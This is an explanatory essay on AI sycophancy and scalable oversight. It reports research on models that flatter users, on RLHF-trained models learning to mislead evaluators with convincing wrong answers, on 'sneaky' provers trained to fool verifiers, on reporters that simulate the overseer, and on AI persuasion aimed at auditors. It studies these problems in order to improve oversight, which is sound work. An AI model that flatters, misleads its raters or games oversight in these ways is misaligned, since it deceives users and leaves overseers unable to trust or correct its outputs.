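In approval training, the AI takes the employee's place, the human rater takes the manager's, and the rating is the pay. M is what the rater already believes. H is anything that gives this belief away, such as a user's remark that they think the answer is India, a stored profile of the user, or a misconception that most people share. The AI doesn't need any wish to please. Training strengthens whatever scored well, and answers close to the rater's belief will tend to score well when the rater can't check them. If the rater can check, for example by running a program on thorough tests, the rating can depend on X and the incentive to echo disappears. (MONA would not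 remove this incentive, because flattery takes only one step.)

The comparison is imperfect. Many raters value a correction, so they don't reward answers only for matching M. Prendergast's manager also already has an opinion, whereas a rater may form one while reading the AI's answer. An AI can therefore earn approval by changing the rater's opinion as well as by guessing it.

### Early evidence from human ratings

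*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, was the first detailed test of whether ratings encourage sycophancy. It began by showing that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users questioned correct answers, one early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%.

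The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's records of which answer in each pair a person preferred. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

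Training usually replaces the raters with a preference model, a program that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's preference model a set of misconceptions, each with a reply that agreed persuasively and a reply that corrected the user. The model ranked the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually ranked the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

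Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against the preference model. But when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. Sycophancy was also present before this stage of training began, so training on approval could not have been its only source.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's written rules already discouraged sycophancy.

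The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the launch also failed to catch the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update. It had used approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the user trial was bound to look favourable if the model had become too agreeable.

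OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised changes to training and to the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

### How flattery affects people

The most thorough experiments on users are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts in which forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, still sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

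In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds, and for half of them the AI was sycophantic. These people were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's answers more highly. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic AI scored 13% higher on people's intention to use it again and 8% to 9% higher on two measures of trust.

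The researchers had instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore compares a flattering AI with a critical one, and part of the size of these effects may come from the critical one. An AI that weighed each case on its merits would probably have fallen somewhere in between.

Two experiments that used imagined scenarios avoid some of this problem. Participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either agreed with the forum or sycophantically took their side. Those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read the other reply, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

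Cheng and colleagues also found that people called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the non-sycophantic one. This matters for approval training because raters can't penalise flattery they don't recognise.

### Wrong answers that look right

An AI can also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of approval training. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

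The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward based on human judgments of this kind of argument and once with a general reward based on chatbot users' preferences. Evaluators of programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

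| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

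This failure has the same cause as sycophancy, since training in both cases rewards what the rater will believe, but it isn't sycophancy in the strict sense because the evaluators had expressed no opinion for the model to echo. It may also be more dangerous for an overseer, who can learn to distrust an advisor that always agrees but will find it harder to guard against one that presents a bad solution well.

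### How much comes from approval training?

Research from late 2026 suggests that approval training is a smaller cause of sycophancy than early work implied. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then learns to imitate example answers (instruction tuning), and then goes through preference training, which is the approval stage. The table gives each model's sycophancy score just before and after preference training.

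| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Sided with the user's opinion | Flattered the user in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were already highly sycophantic before this training began. The largest late increase came from a further stage that rewards answers a program can verify, after which OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%.

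Despite these results, approval training may still be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues point out that larger AI models, which had themselves been through approval training, wrote many of the example answers for instruction tuning, so the small models may have picked up its effects indirectly. In all three sets of preference data, the answers raters preferred also activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the answers they rejected.

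Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, found that the effect depends on who does the rating. In three collections of human ratings, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries to study how their values differ. Much of this preference was for agreeing with correct claims. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

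Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which follow written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Training a small model with criteria that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with criteria that played them down. Emphasising values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

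The largest effect they measured came after training, when placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is a problem for strategic conformance, because an advisor can't match a controller's style without knowing something about the controller. In Prendergast's terms, a profile gives the advisor a good guess at what the manager thinks.

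### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The problem becomes harder when the AI is better at the task than the people who rate it. Their ratings will then contain mistakes that the AI could have avoided, and training may teach it to make them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a small AI model in the human's place:

1. They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new cases, with some mistakes.
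2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak model and this best case the strong model had closed:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the best case is 90%, the strong model has closed half the gap. A strong model that copied every label, including the wrong ones, would close none of it.

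The strong models almost always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the weakest supervisors produced almost no improvement. The results were worst on the task closest to approval training, predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where the strong models usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

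The strong models still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions, a student that is always right will agree with it 70% of the time. A student that agrees 85% of the time must be repeating at least half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the errors. However, larger students repeated fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

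Whether a student copies an error depends partly on how easy the error is to learn. A supervisor who mislabels one solution in ten at random gives the student no consistent error to imitate, but one who labels every solution unsafe teaches a simple rule. A student that adopts this rule will fit the labels better than one that judges safety correctly. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy than those of a small AI model, because a strong model will have learned a lot about how people think. Their results may therefore be too optimistic for models trained by human overseers.

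Later work has narrowed down when students avoid their supervisors' errors. Much of the ability seems to come from what the student already knows. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports, from tests on hundreds of partly trained language models, that this ability appears only after enough pre-training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that developers should avoid training the student on the weak labels for too long. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one, because the student's gain also depends on how the supervisor's errors relate to its own.

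Developers can also discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a program learns from a small set of correct answers to predict when the supervisor is reliable, and the student trains only on the labels from those cases. Those correct answers may be unavailable when no person can do the task.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Claude agents doing the same research then closed 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the improvement vanished in production. The agents had found a method that worked extremely well in one test setting, not a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models.

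### Reducing sycophancy without rewarding disagreement

One remedy follows from Prendergast's model: make ratings depend on the truth more often. Suppose developers verify a fraction c of the answers and reward only correct ones, while in the rest the raters reward whatever they believe. Honesty and echoing earn different rewards only where the raters are wrong. If a verified answer counts w times as much as an unverified one, honesty earns more on average when

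w × c > 1 − c

If verified and unverified answers counted equally, developers would have to verify more than half of them. If they verify only 10%, each verified answer has to count more than nine times as much as an unverified one. This result doesn't depend on how often the raters are wrong, provided that developers randomly select which answers to verify. It also fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which adding users' thumbs-up data weakened the signal that had restrained sycophancy.

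Better ratings can't eliminate sycophancy on their own. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and selected the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time when Claude 2's preference model made the selection. With a perfect judge of truthfulness, the figure was about 25%, presumably because some sets of replies contained no truthful reply. This supports Yang and colleagues' argument that developers should start earlier, with the example answers a model learns to imitate.

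Burns and colleagues had some success when they changed the training to reward the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer errors. The method helped less, or even did harm, when the two models were close in ability. It also risks making a confidently wrong model harder to correct.

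AI may speed up the search for other methods. In August 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which Claude trained models to reduce common failures, including sycophancy, as measured by public tests.

Designers of a personalised advisor could also restrict the controller's profile to the parts of the system that need it. The part that chooses between safe manoeuvres needs the profile because it records preferences, such as sending A behind B. If the profile never reaches the part that calculates whether A's path is clear, it can't bias that calculation towards what the controller prefers.

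All of these methods need a test that doesn't reward disagreement for its own sake. The critical AI in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues would have passed any test that counted only flattery, although its instructions made it ignore the facts as much as the flattering AI did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it "inappropriate pushback" when an AI strongly challenges a valid claim. But their main measure counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model could improve its score by challenging everyone.

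Suppose an overseer is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. One advisor agrees with 95% of the overseer's correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Another agrees with 60% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Both are only 5 percentage points more likely to agree with a correct answer than with a wrong one, so neither is much good at telling them apart. The second advisor looks far less sycophantic because it objects to 90 of the 200 wrong answers, while the first objects to only 20. But the second also objects to 320 correct answers, compared with 40 for the first, so only 22% of its objections are justified, compared with 33% for the first.

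A fair test would therefore include cases where the overseer is right and cases where the overseer is wrong. For the crossing, designers could run the same traffic twice, once with a controller who believes A's path is clear and once with one who doubts it. They could then repeat both runs with a third aircraft in the way. The advisor should report the third aircraft to both controllers when it is there and to neither when it isn't.

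## Can overseers check advice better than their own?

When an AI is better at a task than the person supervising it, both its best advice and its mistakes will often look wrong to that person. Suppose an advisor tells a controller to slow aircraft A by 20 knots although nothing is near it. The advisor may have predicted a queue of arrivals half an hour ahead, or it may have the wrong position for A. The controller sees the same instruction either way, and would have left A alone in both cases. With the error rates used earlier, 1% for the AI and 20% for the overseer, an overseer who always preferred their own answer would be wrong in 96% of disagreements.

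An overseer can still catch errors if checking the advice is easier than producing it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, without knowing how somebody found the numbers. Much advice can't be checked so easily, and the controller then has to rely on what the advisor reports, for example that A's path is clear or that slowing down now will save time later.

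### The facts, or what the overseer would conclude

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could train an AI to report what it knows about things they can't see. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera could still produce a video that looks good.

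To predict that video correctly, the AI must have worked out somewhere in its calculations that the tampering would happen. The overseers would therefore like to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on those calculations. They can add a part to the model, called a reporter, and train it to answer such questions. But they can train it only on questions whose answers they know, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

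- A *direct translator* looks up what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The same thing could happen in air traffic control. Suppose the controller's screen shows aircraft based on their transponder signals, and an advisor receives both those signals and raw radar echoes. The controller asks the advisor whether aircraft A's path is clear.

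| Traffic in A's path | Controller's screen | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Empty | Clear | Clear |
| Aircraft with a working transponder | Shows the aircraft | Not clear | Not clear |
| Aircraft with a failed transponder | Empty | Not clear | Clear |

Controllers can be sure of the answer only when the screen shows everything, so the training questions will all resemble the top two rows. The reporters give identical answers to those questions, and no amount of training on similar ones would separate them. Testing on held-out questions wouldn't help either, because someone has to know those answers too. The reporters' answers differ only when the screen is wrong, which is when controllers most need an accurate answer.

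Human mistakes make the problem worse. If controllers mislabel some training questions, a simulator will fit those labels better than a translator will, so training will favour the simulator.

Designers could hide an aircraft from the screen and train the reporter on what they know. That would penalise a reporter that simulates the controller, but not one that simulates the designers, which would still miss any aircraft that nobody had detected. Better sensors help in the same limited way. Christiano and his coauthors are reluctant to depend on adding sensors, partly because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor.

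A human simulator is the extreme form of an advisor that gives the answer its overseer would have given, because it matches the overseer's factual beliefs as well as their preferences. The argument shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and they also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, strong models copied some of the errors of the weaker supervisors that trained them, which suggests that real systems may fall somewhere between simulating the overseer and reporting honestly.

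Researchers can also try to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity instead of asking it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple formula applied to the models' internal activity could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. When nobody knows them, it is harder to tell whether such a formula has found what the model knows or what people would believe.

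### Training for reasoning that people can check

Another approach is to train an advisor to justify its answers in a way a less capable overseer can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if a checker accepts it when it is correct and rejects a similar-looking wrong one.

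OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on its highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

The researchers then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a model with far less computing power behind it, judges them. Each round has three steps:

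1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, become training material for the next verifier.

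A helpful solution that the verifier scores 0.5 above average earns a reward of 0.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. Any solution with a below-average score gets −1, even if it is correct. A wrong but fairly convincing solution can therefore earn more than a correct one that is unclear to the verifier. When the researchers gave correctness priority instead, however, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

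To test whether people also found solutions written for a small model clear, the researchers collected about 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so accepting everything would have been right only half the time. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, and the prover solved considerably more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

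People also found sneaky solutions harder to catch as the rounds went on. But this result comes from a pilot study with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain part of it.

Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions became repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. An overseer who closely resembles the advisor misses the errors they share and, if this suspicion is right, is also a poor choice for training the advisor to be clear.

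The contractors could probably have solved these problems themselves with a few more minutes, so the experiment tested people who lacked time rather than skill. Training also required the correct answers. For advice beyond human ability, developers would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that the advice stayed clear on harder ones. The reporter in the vault depends on the same uncertain step.

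The tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer however works best and having a second model rewrite the solution for the overseer. Kim and Lee (2026) developed this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by training a "translator" to put a fixed solver's solutions into a checkable form. The overseer then reads an argument that may have little to do with how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable if the argument is complete, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. If the argument has gaps, the translator has to leave them visible, or it will only make the solver's mistakes look more plausible.

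Reasoning can be legible to an overseer without resembling their own. A controller who always sends the slower aircraft behind the faster one can follow an argument based on fuel if they can check each step. Legibility is a weaker requirement than matching the controller's reasoning process, and it lets the advisor reach a conclusion the controller would never have reached.

### Teaching the overseer

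Developers can try to bring the overseer's understanding closer to the advisor's instead of simplifying the advice. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They searched its internal representations for chess concepts that people didn't know but might be able to learn, and taught them to four grandmasters.

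All four players improved. According to the 2023 version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, their scores on test positions rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages would fit tests of 12 positions for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the smallest gain was one position, and the combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The researchers also describe a case in which a player failed to learn the idea.

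A "correct" answer in this study was the move AlphaZero would have played, so the grandmasters learned to agree with the advisor more often. This reverses strategic conformance, because the overseer comes to resemble the machine. In chess this is mostly an advantage, since AlphaZero is rarely wrong by human standards and the result of a game shows who played better. But a controller who learned to choose as an optimiser does might also learn its blind spots, and would then be less likely to catch its errors. To show that teaching improves oversight, researchers would have to test whether the trained players notice when AlphaZero's move is a mistake.

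Teaching overseers could still reduce the number of good moves that other safeguards rule out. MONA, for example, trains an AI on approval given before the results of its actions are known, which rules out good moves that the overseer wouldn't recognise as good. An overseer who has learned the idea behind such a move could approve it.

Schut and colleagues deliberately looked for concepts that people could learn, so it is unclear how far teaching can go. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early stages of processing represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper stages, which are responsible for its strongest play. Such a program's most valuable knowledge may be the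 hardest to put into human terms.

### A proof that specialists did not recognise

Sometimes an overseer can check a result without understanding how the AI reached it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

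For example, suppose every town on a map needs a number from 0 to 9, and every road has a rule such as "the second town's number is three more than the first's", starting again at 0 after 9. Once one town has its number, the rules determine its neighbours' numbers. If all the rules can be obeyed at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each number for one town and following the roads. The problem becomes difficult when some rules conflict. The conjecture is that, with enough possible numbers, it is NP-hard to distinguish maps where some choice of numbers obeys 99% of the rules from maps where no choice obeys even 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

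Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions to the AI's proof from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down an answer so that a few spot checks can show whether it is valid. Moshkovitz knew the usual codes and found that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code". Moshkovitz also called the paper impossible to read without AI help. The day after the paper's release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

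Specialists would have had good reason to reject this proof if acceptance had depended on familiarity. But OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a small number of rules. A compact program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. It applies the same rules whether a code seems natural or bizarre, and whether the proof is by a student, a professor or an AI.

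People still have to check that the computer has proved the right thing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes an earlier set of Lean proofs with no unproven steps, and points out that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. This is much easier than following the proof, because a statement is usually far shorter. The specialists had known for decades what the conjecture said, and they needed that understanding to check the statement, but they didn't need to be able to recognise the answer.

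Formal proof is the clearest case in which an overseer can accept advice far better than their own without trusting the advisor. Lean accepts every complete and correct formal proof and rejects every flawed one, so a mathematician never has to weigh the AI's record against their own doubts. This avoids the problem that most of an overseer's disagreements with a very accurate AI are false alarms.

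### What a controller can check

Most advice can't be checked this completely. A proof needs an exact statement of what would make the answer right and assumptions that hold, and an instruction to an aircraft usually has neither.

A computer could prove that, in still air, aircraft A and B will pass 5 nautical miles apart if A turns right at once by just over 10 degrees. If the pilot starts the turn 30 seconds late, each aircraft will have flown another 4 nautical miles, and the same turn will leave only about 4.5 between them. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that A turns at once was false. Designers could ask for a proof that allows for a delay of up to 30 seconds, which would require a turn of a little over 11 degrees. They could then allow for wind, a misheard instruction or a sudden descent by B. Each allowance adds distance, and nobody can list everything that might happen.

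Even a perfect proof that an air traffic control instruction keeps aircraft separated would not show that the instruction is a good one. Controllers weigh fuel, effort and fairness differently, so there is no agreed definition of a good instruction to use in a proof.

Overseers still have partial checks, such as the solution space diagram, simulations like Agent Mallard's and tests on recorded traffic. None of them requires the advice to look familiar, but they depend on data. If the display and the advisor both rely on transponders, an aircraft whose transponder has failed will be missing from both, so at least one check should use a different source.

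A controller can sometimes check part of the claim that an advisory is the best available. If both planned routes are straight lines, no solution can make them shorter. The small turn for both aircraft adds about 0.6 nautical miles in total, so no other solution can save more than that. Even without knowing the best solution, the controller can see that looking for it would gain almost nothing.

The instruction to slow A because of a queue half an hour ahead is harder to judge, since the benefit depends on a forecast. But the controller can check its downsides. Flying at 460 knots instead of 480 for 10 minutes delays A by about 25 seconds, and the display will show whether the lower speed creates a conflict. If it doesn't, the controller risks little by accepting, even without knowing whether the forecast is right. The same reasoning would not justify accepting an unexplained detour of 100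 miles.

### Explanations that persuade

An overseer who can't check advice can ask the advisor to explain it, but a good explanation may persuade the overseer whether or not the advice is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI has become in experiments with almost 7,000 people. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader.

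The strongest human persuaders in that experiment were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had helped to choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could earn bonuses for success. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

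The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

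People hardly noticed when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also correlated with feeling that one had learned a lot about as strongly as accurate claims did. An overseer who judges an explanation by how informative it seems may therefore be measuring its length.

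These were members of the public discussing political opinions with an AI instructed to persuade them. A controller with a radar display is better placed to spot a false claim about traffic, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 for those who knew less). The effect also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later, but that is little help to an overseer who has to decide within a minute.

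Persuasion is most dangerous when the advisor was trained on approval. Earlier experiments showed that such training can make an advisor's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers right more often. A human simulator would be particularly persuasive, because it gives the conclusion its overseer would have drawn anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with objectives of its own could use persuasion to influence its auditors.

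Designers should therefore judge an explanation by how well it helps people tell good advice from bad, not by how much it raises acceptance. For this reason, the contractors in the prover-verifier experiment saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Contrastive explanations failed this kind of test because they didn't help people reject the AI's mistakes.

A second AI can help the overseer judge an explanation by looking for flaws in it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. Criticisms can also be persuasive but wrong, so designers need to measure how often they lead people to reject good advice. A criticism is most useful when it directs the overseer to something they can check themselves, such as a sentence in a summary that the original text contradicts.

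The same applies to the explanation. Suppose the advisor says that slowing A will keep it 7 miles from all other traffic, delay it by 25 seconds and save 10 minutes of waiting at the destination. The controller can check the first two claims on the display and with simple arithmetic. The third depends on the forecast, and 300 more words about arrival queues would make it more persuasive but no easier to check. A short explanation that marks the saving as a forecast and gives the advisor's record on similar forecasts would help the controller more.
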